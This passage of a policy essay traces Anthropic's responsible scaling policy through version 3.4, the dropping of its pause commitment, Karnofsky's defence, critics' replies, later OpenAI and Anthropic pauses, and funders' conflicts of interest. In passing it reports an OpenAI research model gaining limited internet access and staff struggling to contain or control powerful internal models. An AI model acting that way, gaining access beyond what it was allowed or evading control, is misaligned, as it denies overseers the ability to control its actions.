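The federal government could still change this. It was able to remove Fable from the market because Anthropic ran the model on servers it controlled. But Khawam (2026) pointed out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work against published weights only at the right chokepoints. Thorlin (2026) argued in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings had also left the federal government only a narrow legal path to regulating open-weight models.

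Officials who wanted to keep a dangerous open model from spreading would therefore have to stop it before publication. That makes the secret 30-day review far more important for open developers than for closed ones. Anthropic could negotiate after releasing Fable and put it back on sale with new safeguards, but an open developer would have to settle every objection before release, without knowing what the tests were.

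## 2026: Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety policy. On 24 February 2026, while lawmakers were making such policies compulsory, it adopted version 3.0 of its own, the responsible scaling policy (RSP). The new version dropped the policy's central promise, which was to pause if Anthropic's models became dangerous faster than the company could protect them.

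The withdrawal is the best test so far of the charge that standards legitimize scaling. Pause advocates complained in 2023 that RSPs made scaling acceptable now in return for a promise to stop later. Anthropic benefited from that promise for almost two and a half years, then withdrew it before it ever had to pause.

### From version 1 to version 3.4

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures", a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

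Version 2.0 widened the exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government, much as METR's escape clause had suggested.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
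|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Introduced safety levels and the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Widened the exception; allowed six months between tests instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping states' weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Exempted level 3 security from having to stop sophisticated insiders |
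| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause; added a safety roadmap and risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold; stated that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
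| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Still the current version in December 2026 |

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it admitted some lapses under version 1. It had finished one round of tests three days late, which hardly matters. It had also run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed its tests in one field to provide the promised sixfold safety buffer. The last lapse was more serious because the buffer was supposed to protect the public from whatever the tests missed, although Anthropic judged the risk minimal.

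Version 2.2, which Anthropic described as a minor revision, relaxed the security standard for level 3 in the same month that the company first activated its level 3 safeguards and had to meet that standard.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation for the industry. As Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could lower if its rivals had weaker ones, and now starts from weaker safeguards that it will strengthen if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

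Anthropic also removed a threshold that its models were approaching. Version 2 required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals if that model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do this, but conceded that it was becoming harder to be confident and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic released version 3.0 without that threshold. The remaining threshold was the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

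Anthropic also removed references to hacking from its policy. The policy had never set a formal threshold for hacking, and Williams and Freund guessed that Anthropic no longer thought hacking was likely to cause a catastrophe. Within two months of the change, the company announced Mythos, which had exceptional hacking abilities, and in June the government forced Anthropic's best models off the market because of fears about hacking.

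In place of the old commitment, Anthropic promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on but may change. It also promised a risk report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models that it uses internally. If it decides to go ahead partly because its rivals are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. An outside expert must review a report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a significant amount of the text, though since version 3.2 the trust can ask for a review in other cases.

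Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives much more detail than a pass or fail mark. One chapter builds an argument from separate claims, including that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and then lists ways the argument might be wrong. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude is an odd choice of reviewer because it is Anthropic's own model and the report is about whether Anthropic's models can be trusted.

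### Three reasons for giving up the promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that test results were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models could pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, there are also more powerful models to worry about.

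An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose 10 percent of new models are dangerous, and that all of the dangerous models and half of the harmless ones pass an easy test of biological knowledge. Any model that fails is then harmless, but one that passes has an 18 percent chance of being dangerous, which is too high to ignore but probably too low to persuade a government to stop the industry.

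Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to show other companies and governments. Ambiguous tests explain well why that didn't work, but they are a weaker reason for withdrawing its own commitment, because a cautious company can treat an uncertain result as a dangerous one. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it activated level 3. It could be cautious then because the safeguards were a manageable burden, and a pause would have been a much greater one.

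The second reason was political. Governments were prioritising growth and competition, and Anthropic thought that safety discussions had so far made no progress in Washington. This view was reasonable in February but out of date by June, after federal officials had set up a testing programme and ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model.

The third reason was that no company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found security good enough to resist the world's most capable hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined levels 4 and 5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. That seems right, and Anthropic deserves credit for announcing the change instead of quietly weakening the definitions. But if no company can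 secure a model that needs these safeguards, perhaps no company should build one yet.

### Karnofsky's retrospective

Karnofsky published a long personal account on the day version 3.0 came out. He had joined Anthropic full time in January 2025, begun pushing for the change a month later, and led the work on the new policy. He accepted much of the responsibility for it. One reader was astonished that people had debated the change at such length without mentioning Karnofsky's financial interest, given that his wife is Anthropic's president.

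According to Karnofsky, he and METR wanted public targets in 2023 to make companies hurry to build protections, because missing a target would be embarrassing. They also wanted the companies' practices to give lawmakers something to copy, and testing to help people agree about how dangerous AI was becoming. He said that a voluntary pause without regulation behind it was never a core goal, and that he had never wanted responsible companies to slow down alone while others raced ahead.

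He thought the policy had worked best on jailbreaks. He believed Anthropic's defences against people who want help with chemical and biological weapons were stronger than they would have been without something like the RSP. Researchers had prioritized classifiers, AI systems that screen questions and answers, largely because level 3 required them. Engineers also had to run the classifiers cheaply in every product, other staff had to deal with customers whose innocent questions the classifiers blocked, and partners who sold the models had to use them too. Many of these people had more urgent things to do, but the policy made it clear to everyone that the company's leaders wanted this done.

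This is the best evidence that an if-then commitment can change what a company does. It comes from Karnofsky, an employee with a stake in the outcome, but he was arguing for a weaker policy and admitted that he didn't know whether the protection had been worth the effort. Anthropic added that some other companies had since introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons.

The effect on security was more mixed. Anthropic hired more security staff and limited how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal the very large files that contain a model's weights. Karnofsky feared that this had drawn attention away from duller measures that would protect against a wider range of attacks.

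Karnofsky thought the policy had failed badly at the higher levels. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy implied that the company would then need to protect its weights from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that it would amount to a pause. The target was too far out of reach to help anyone plan. Staff could either gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope that the thresholds were further away than they seemed.

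It also put pressure on the people who assessed the models. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold might badly damage the company and, in Karnofsky's view, do little good for the public. He had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the protections were nearly strong enough. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

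This is a serious problem for the standards-first strategy, because any threshold with burdensome consequences will create the same pressure. A company can remove the consequences, as Anthropic did, or let somebody else judge the results. Karnofsky favoured outside review and hoped to start it soon, but didn't want to commit to it yet. A reviewer with access to secret information could criticise the company in public, and the company could not easily defend itself without revealing the secrets. He also had trouble finding suitable reviewers, because many of Anthropic's staff had friends in AI safety organisations and might become donors to them.

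He had concluded that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and gave the example of a runner who gets a better time by aiming for a personal best than for a world record. The early evidence from the roadmap is encouraging. One goal was to build an internal system that found as many serious jailbreaks as the hundreds of outsiders who search for them in return for rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, though Anthropic judged its own success.

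Karnofsky thought that RSPs had supplied much of the content of the recent AI laws, but that no government had come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause. A reader objected that Europe's code of practice did require something like a pause, since a company that signs it may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. The reader was right, and Anthropic had signed the code. But each company decides for itself what risk is acceptable, so in practice the code gives companies a lot of discretion.

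Karnofsky doubted that any leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this, so he saw little harm in admitting it. He thought that in the political climate of early 2026, a company that paused by itself would look deluded and would help its rivals recruit and raise money. He didn't rule out ever pausing, and had a private document describing when a pause might be right. But he had very little confidence that anyone could write those conditions into a binding rule in advance.

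### What the critics wanted back

Few critics wanted Anthropic to restore the old policy. Mowshowitz thanked the company for announcing the change before it needed to break its word. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, called the old RSP "obviously unworkable". He wanted Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but thought that if it stopped because of the RSP, it would look as if it had accidentally sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

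They objected to what Anthropic had gained from the promise in the meantime. Habryka recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. Some had said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Hubinger had once rebuked a critic for failing to see that the conditions for pausing "are very clear". After version 3.0, he explained that he had meant only that the conditions were clear, not that Anthropic would never change them.

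Mowshowitz also reproduced an exchange between Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee. Ó hÉigeartaigh accused Anthropic and its staff of using the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider strict laws. Thomas conceded that he and his colleagues had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and that this showed poor judgment. He agreed that the RSP had played some part in recruitment, but rejected the accusation about voluntary measures, saying that the policy was supposed to make strict laws more likely by showing that if-then commitments worked.

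Thomas's concessions are good evidence that the RSP made scaling respectable among people who worried about AI and were deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it. This group is small, but Anthropic needed its talent and approval. The more important part of the charge is that the RSP led legislators to give up on stricter laws, and nobody in the exchange named one who did.

Readers of Karnofsky's account also quoted his earlier work against him. In 2023 he was excited that RSPs might produce a broad consensus around "conditional pausing". *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* described companies promising that "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development". One reader thought this would be a strange thing to write if he meant that companies would delay only when their rivals did.

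Karnofsky replied that the same article suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals were close to building something more capable. He had also written in 2023 that consensus would lead to regulation, an odd point to stress if he had been counting on voluntary pauses. The record mostly supports him, and even Habryka agreed that Karnofsky had always described the commitments as weaker than others at Anthropic did.

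That defence works less well for the company than for Karnofsky. Under version 2, Anthropic could relax its safeguards only if a rival had passed a threshold without protections or was about to. Mowshowitz pointed out that under version 3 Anthropic may be the first to do so. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic was arguably in the lead by then, so its rivals could have said the same about it.

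Karnofsky and Mowshowitz also disagreed about whether the anger was useful. Karnofsky wanted companies to face some criticism for revising their commitments, but less than he had met with. He wished people would judge a revision by whether it was a good idea, without assuming that a company does wrong whenever it loosens a commitment. Mowshowitz thought that only the fear of an angry reaction had ever enforced the commitments. Companies that get used to revising their policies without much criticism have little reason to keep an inconvenient promise, but if every change provokes fury, they may promise nothing or stick to a rule they know is bad.

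Several critics thought Anthropic was treating the political climate as something it could not influence. One reader argued that Amodei could make a pause more politically realistic by telling the public it was possible and desirable. Karnofsky had faced the same objection in 2023, and he had answered it no better by 2026. He said he was sad that there was so little interest in adequate regulation, but he wrote about this lack of interest as something that had happened to Anthropic.

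The withdrawal also made the standards less worthwhile for anyone who hopes for a strict law. In the hypothetical example from the 2023 debate, voluntary standards cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 18 percent, and were worth having unless they lowered the chance of a strict law by more than 15 percentage points. If standards without a commitment to pause cut the risk only to 19 percent, that threshold falls to about 7 percentage points.

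### GovAI's verdict

Williams and Freund wrote their analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Open Philanthropy had helped to fund. They disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favorably. They considered three choices for Anthropic. It could have kept its commitment and paused, but it believed that doing so would have made it lose its lead and its ability to do useful safety research. It could have kept the commitment and relied on the exception, but then it would have been tempted to argue that it was adding little to the danger even when it was adding a lot. They preferred the third choice, which was to drop the commitment openly and offer something else.

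They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought the public had lost less than it seemed. But they still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release an unacceptably dangerous model. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators. A risk report that admits the danger and defends the release anyway will probably get much less attention.

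Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much. Williams and Freund suggested that it commit to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or to requiring board approval for any model above a certain level of ability. They also thought a company that blames its rivals for its own risky choices should campaign much harder for laws that would bind them all.

They feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the reports and roadmap. By July, the Future of Life Institute had also found weaker commitments to pause at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. This is consistent with what they feared, but Stelling and colleagues had found some companies loosening their policies in 2025, so Anthropic may have been following a trend as much as setting one.

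### The predictions of 2023

Both sides had said in 2023 what they expected, and by December 2026 events had tested many of their predictions and warnings.

| Date | Prediction or warning | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Karnofsky: leading companies would adopt voluntary standards, and governments would copy them | Right. Twelve companies had policies, and Europe, California and New York had made versions of them law |
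| June 2023 | Karnofsky: embarrassment would discourage companies from abandoning a standard | Mostly wrong about pauses. Four leading companies weakened or dropped their commitments |
| July 2023 | Wiblin: if a standard excuses companies whose rivals race ahead, the most reckless company could set the pace | Largely right. Anthropic gave its rivals' behaviour as a main reason for the change |
| October 2023 | Hubinger: companies' promises would become law, and the law would eventually block models that their developers did not understand | Half right. No law blocked models on that ground |
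| October 2023 | Karnofsky: even without strong political support, the public would at least have standards that included conditional pauses | Mostly wrong. Europe's code came closest |
| October 2023 | Campos: an escape clause would leave the commitments without force, because no company thinks it is the reckless one | Right in effect, though Anthropic rewrote its policy instead of using the clause |
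| October 2023 | Campos: policymakers would accept a weak version, which would keep out stricter rules | Right about the weak version. New York's rewritten bill fits the rest, but it had other causes too |

Supporters' predictions about how widely the policies would spread held up well, as did critics' predictions about how firmly companies would keep to them. Karnofsky can fairly reply that two of the failures concern pauses, which he says were never the main aim. But in 2023 he had presented conditional pauses as what the public would get if politics went badly. Politics did go badly, and the public in the United States got disclosure rules instead of pauses.

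Mowshowitz also cites, without a date, Hubinger's prediction that Anthropic's commitments had a substantial chance of forcing it to pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was near zero. Hubinger now says people should have less faith in the theory behind RSPs. He had always argued that RSPs would work only if they led to regulation, and he no longer expects the kind of regulation he had in mind.

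Some claims of foresight are harder to confirm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded MIRI, asked people in 2026 to recognise that he had been right to call Anthropic's policy empty. A LessWrong reader searched his public writing and did not find him saying so in advance. Habryka replied that Yudkowsky had made such predictions at a conference in 2024, in front of Anthropic staff and about 30 other people. That may well be true, but it would be a year later than 2023, and nobody produced a record of what he said or how confident he was.

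Critics also claimed to have warned Anthropic that its thresholds were too ambiguous. When one of the company's defenders asked for examples, especially of anyone who had proposed clearer thresholds that would have worked, the critics offered little. Among those who wrote in 2023, Campos came closest to such a warning. He complained that nobody could say whether a threshold was in the right place because the companies had not decided how much risk to accept, but that is a different problem from being unable to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky himself recognized part of the second problem in 2024, when he wrote that passing the easier tests would not show that a model was dangerous.

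### Companies stop for other reasons

Later in 2026, the two leading American laboratories, starting with OpenAI, paused work on AI models, which Karnofsky had thought no company would do because of an RSP. Axios reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, that OpenAI was pausing some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It described this second pause and the changes that followed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release.

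OpenAI's 11-day pause looks much like the conditional pause that METR had recommended, since the company stopped after something went wrong and strengthened its safeguards before resuming. It counts against the view that competition makes even a short unilateral pause impossible. But an accident prompted the pause, whereas the standards-first strategy relies on tests to give warning before anything goes wrong. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume, and the pause was far shorter than the six months that the Future of Life Institute had asked for.

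On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the companies had found it hard to contain or control models far more powerful than anything they sold. Some employees thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said its new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

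Supporters of standards can cite the report as evidence that the companies were at least running tests that alarmed their own staff. But it weakens their case on what happens after such a result. An if-then commitment is supposed to settle the response in advance, while everyone is calm and nobody knows whose model will be affected. Anthropic had withdrawn its commitment nine months earlier, and its employees were now arguing about whether to stop without an agreed rule to appeal to. One advantage of Version 3.0 is that its risk reports cover some unreleased models, so the public may eventually learn from Anthropic how dangerous it thinks those models are.

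Six days later, Anthropic announced a delay of its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

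Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so. A six-week pause might not qualify. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the company's shares rose by about 7 percent after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected the pause to hurt it much, though they may also have been reacting to rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work, which is probably better evidence that it was giving something up.

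The delay fits Karnofsky's argument that a company can do the right thing without having committed to it in advance. It counts somewhat against his prediction that a company slowing down alone would look deluded, though opinion had changed a great deal since February. The delay is weak support at best for the standards-first strategy, because Amodei presented it as a voluntary precaution, and a company can decide not to take voluntary precautions.

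In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also supplied some of the evidence needed to support the charge of legitimation. He argued that careful developers could make the risks of AI "very small" and rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is very close to what Leahy and Gabe had accused him of in 2023, which was using his company's safety work to explain why a halt was unnecessary.

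But he was no longer asking the public to rely on that work alone. He wanted laws that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the companies, and limit how quickly developers could use one model to build the next. Lotz quoted him as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Only six weeks earlier, Politico had published Anthropic's draft of a bill that would have overridden many state laws. Even if the RSP had once helped Anthropic argue against stricter rules, the company was not using it that way now.

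The RSP had not quieted Anthropic's critics either. According to Nolan, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On the day the company went public, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more powerful model for recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

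In the October version of its roadmap, Anthropic promises a policy framework on the pace of AI research by mid-January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company expects to decide that month whether its own delay has been long enough.

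## 2024 to 2026: what the funders changed and what they kept

As Anthropic loosened its commitments, critics also questioned the philanthropists who had backed the standards-first strategy. In 2023 Open Philanthropy had answered doubts about its motives mainly with assurances. Outsiders can now compare those assurances with the choices the organisation, its donors and its staff have made since.

### Old ties to Anthropic and new ones

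Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. By then he had little to do with grants, but he had overseen them for years. He thought the organisation would benefit from less confusion about his role, especially since his wife was president of a major AI company. He kept his seat on its board for the time being and continued to promote if-then commitments.

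A reader of Karnofsky's announcement thought the move made his conflict of interest more alarming, because he would now be trying to influence national policy. The reader guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money from a pause, and asked whether he was doing anything about the conflict, such as selling shares.

Karnofsky replied that his wife had no plans to sell her whole stake, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights. He also thought selling would make little difference, since he still couldn't claim to be impartial about a company his wife ran. He believed the policies he supported would, if anything, reduce the value of the shares, but he didn't expect everyone to find this reassuring.

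The sums have since grown to billions of dollars. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) cited a Forbes estimate that each of Anthropic's seven cofounders held about 1.8 percent of the company. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was worth $965 billion, which would make a 1.8 percent stake worth about $17 billion. A law that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost Karnofsky's household $1.7 billion on paper.

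But all seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, so about $1.4 billion of that loss would fall on the causes they support. The pledge makes greed a less convincing explanation for Karnofsky's views. It also gives him an unselfish reason to want Anthropic to prosper, which he may find harder to notice than a selfish one.

Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, reported that Karnofsky had joined Anthropic in January 2025 and was working on its responsible scaling policy. The company had not announced the hiring. His departure from Open Philanthropy had made it clearer who controlled the grants, but a year later the strategy's best-known advocate was working for one of the companies the strategy was supposed to restrain.

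Others took similar routes. Carnegie's president, Tino Cuéllar, had welcomed Karnofsky's interest in AI risk. According to Anthropic, Cuéllar became a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026 and later stepped down to join the company. Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving the job he had held since 2019 so he could help design Claude's character.

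Muehlhauser gave up his seat on Anthropic's board in 2024. Anthropic said he wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. He said the seat conflicted with that work and with the organisation's policy advocacy. One commentator did not see the conflict, and thought that if Anthropic found strong regulation awkward, something was wrong at Anthropic. But a director has duties to the company, and someone who directs money to groups that lobby for AI rules shouldn't also have duties to a business those rules would cover.

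Moskovitz had promised in 2023 to put any returns from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, he and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in the company into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. If that is right, he went beyond the promise, because the couple can no longer spend the money on themselves.

The transfer leaves the institutional conflict in place. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in January 2025 and at 16 times as much by the middle of 2026, so the vehicle's shares are probably worth several times what they were, unless it has sold them. The couple's philanthropy therefore has more money at stake in Anthropic's success than it did when Politico first raised the subject.

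### Muehlhauser's view of the companies

In November 2024 Muehlhauser published a list of corrections to claims about Open Philanthropy. He thought frontier AI companies were "creating enormous risks to humanity" and that their safety and security precautions were inadequate. He wanted people to celebrate and protect whistleblowers. He wrote that several grantees regularly criticised the leading companies, though he thought such criticism was too rare. Grantees his team had recommended also regularly argued for policies that nearly all the frontier companies seemed to oppose, as well as some that the companies tended to support.

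Leahy and Gabe had accused supporters of RSPs of keeping their real fears private. That accusation no longer applied to Muehlhauser after he wrote in a later post that, by his own reasoning, everyone would probably die or be "severely disempowered" if anyone built superintelligence under anything close to current conditions. He had thought so since 2010, though he was less sure once he took other people's opinions into account.

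Muehlhauser was a little careless with his evidence that grantees criticised the companies. He posted a list of examples that a colleague had collected, then withdrew some after a reader pointed out that they came from journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded. SB 1047 is better evidence, because the political arm of one grantee, the Center for AI Safety, sponsored the bill even though most of the large companies opposed it.

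Muehlhauser still believed in the standards-first strategy. He credited most of the concrete progress on the worst AI risks, such as RSPs and the draft of Europe's code of practice, to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. He accepted that the greatest obstacle was a lack of political will, and wanted people who expected superintelligence to kill everyone to say so loudly and repeatedly. But he thought public argument was only a small part of the necessary work.

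A critic replied that this backroom work had probably done more harm than good. The critic thought RSPs had been largely ineffectual and had delayed regulation that didn't rely on labs to supervise themselves. The critic offered this version of the legitimation charge as a best guess and didn't name a law that would otherwise have come sooner.

### Who paid for the pause campaign

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have funded PauseAI US, which organises protests and lobbies Congress for an international treaty to pause frontier AI. Such funding might have been expected if the greatest obstacle was political will. The group's director, Holly Elmore, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so the article's publication there is a small point in Coefficient's favour.

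Elmore's complaint is good evidence that her group got no money, but much weaker evidence about why. Muehlhauser had warned that most guesses about Open Philanthropy's reasons for rejecting a grant were wrong, and that it often turned down work it considered good because another funder was better placed to support it. That may be true, but a funder that doesn't publish its reasons can't expect outsiders to rule out the unflattering ones. One group's experience also doesn't show that no Open Philanthropy grantee ever argued for a pause.

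The clearest record of money for pause advocacy comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants mainly for Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed $88,900 for Elmore's "AI Moratorium Movement", $30,000 for a second moratorium project and $20,000 for PauseAI. Tallinn provided all of this money through a related programme called Lightspeed Grants. The three awards totalled $138,900, less than 1 percent of the $21.29 million the fund expected to distribute in connection with that round.

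The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, also contributed about $1.5 million to the round. It funded four research and policy groups and gave nothing to the three pause projects. This doesn't mean it had lost interest in a pause, since it also campaigned in its own name.

Tallinn's support for PauseAI US then became less reliable. The group received several small advance grants in 2024 but nothing in the main round, and in November it announced that its money would run out at the end of the year. It sought $150,000 for the first half of 2025. One supporter donated $90,000 and complained that the big funders were still overwhelmingly focused on technical safety.

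The group's lobbyist had met with 16 congressional offices since August. Many of the offices he approached had never heard that developers might lose control of AI, and some were surprisingly receptive to a pause. These are his impressions, published in a fundraising appeal, but they suggest that a pause seemed unrealistic in Washington partly because hardly anyone had gone there to ask for one.

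Supporters of standards had their own reason to fund such lobbying. Elmore argued that a group asking for a full pause makes more moderate proposals look reasonable, so her work would help organisations that wanted only testing and disclosure. If she is right, a funder of the standards-first strategy passed up a cheap way to help its own grantees.

Owning part of an AI company doesn't by itself explain much about a funder's decisions on pause projects. Some of PauseAI's supporters blamed Tallinn's investments in DeepMind and Anthropic for his fund's decision, and one thought they might explain the lack of funding for anyone trying to slow those companies down. But Tallinn already had those investments when he paid for the three pause projects in 2023. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, and his foundation seems to have paid for none of the three.

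Tallinn gave more to advocates of a halt in 2025, this time through MIRI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) listed only $54,000 for MIRI. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) listed $1.607 million, although $1.392 million of it depended on MIRI raising matching donations elsewhere.

The fund's method helps explain how an unpopular cause can get money. Each evaluator states how much good another dollar would do at each organisation, and an algorithm spends on behalf of each evaluator in turn. If only one of six evaluators with equal influence thinks a project is worthwhile, a majority vote would reject it, but under this system the project can still get part of that evaluator's share.

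Soares and another senior figure from MIRI were among the six evaluators on the fund's main panel in 2025, and that panel recommended $46,000 for MIRI. Almost all the rest came from a three-person panel that included Mowshowitz. Two of Anthropic's most persistent critics therefore helped decide how one of its early investors gave away his money.

### Money for critics and for present harms

The ethics researchers of 2023 had complained that philanthropists paid people to worry about catastrophe and left others to deal with discrimination and surveillance. Muehlhauser answered that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises, including whether AI posed catastrophic risks at all. He said that grantees often argued for different, sometimes nearly opposite, policies, and that most of the money went to training people and producing basic knowledge.

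This answers the suspicion that the organisation paid people to agree with it, but not Raji's call for more attention to present harms. Muehlhauser's team existed to reduce global catastrophic risks, so even a grantee that doubted those risks could spend its time studying them.

Tallinn's fund took a more direct step in 2024 by setting up a separate panel, the Fairness Track, with three evaluators and its own budget. The panel recommended $2.26 million that year, about 12 percent of the total. Recipients included an AI governance laboratory at Brown University ($326,000), the work of Emma Pierson at the University of California, Berkeley ($365,000), and a group called JUSTICE ($258,000).

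In 2025 the fairness track recommended only $1.8 million, about 5 percent of a much larger total and less than the fund had planned. That figure may exaggerate the decline, because evaluators on every panel also considered applications meant for the other panels. Applicants who had asked to be considered only by the fairness track were to receive $3.6 million, twice what its evaluators recommended.

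The fund also supported people who disagreed with the leading laboratories for other reasons. Campos's AI safety project received $325,800 in 2023, soon after he had attacked RSPs. That was more than twice the combined total for the three pause projects. AI Lab Watch, which monitors the laboratories, received $371,000 in 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that later described the Trump administration's testing order as an involuntary approval system, received nearly $1.5 million over the three rounds. Tallinn was also funding METR, whose tests supporters of the standards-first strategy rely on.

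Other wealthy donors have different priorities. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, funds some safety research, but its wider AI programme focuses on beneficial uses and faster progress.

Tallinn's grants show that someone worried about extinction can also fund work on present harms, work toward a pause and groups that test models. But his fund is much smaller than Coefficient, which by one unofficial estimate gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025. That would be nearly three-quarters of what the main funders spent and more than ten times what Tallinn's fund gave. When Coefficient doesn't fund a kind of work, Tallinn can keep it going but can't make up the shortfall.

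### One couple's preferences

For most of this period, Open Philanthropy's decisions also depended on Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that Good Ventures has no staff and works closely with Coefficient. Open Philanthropy's experts recommended grants, and the couple decided whether to fund them.

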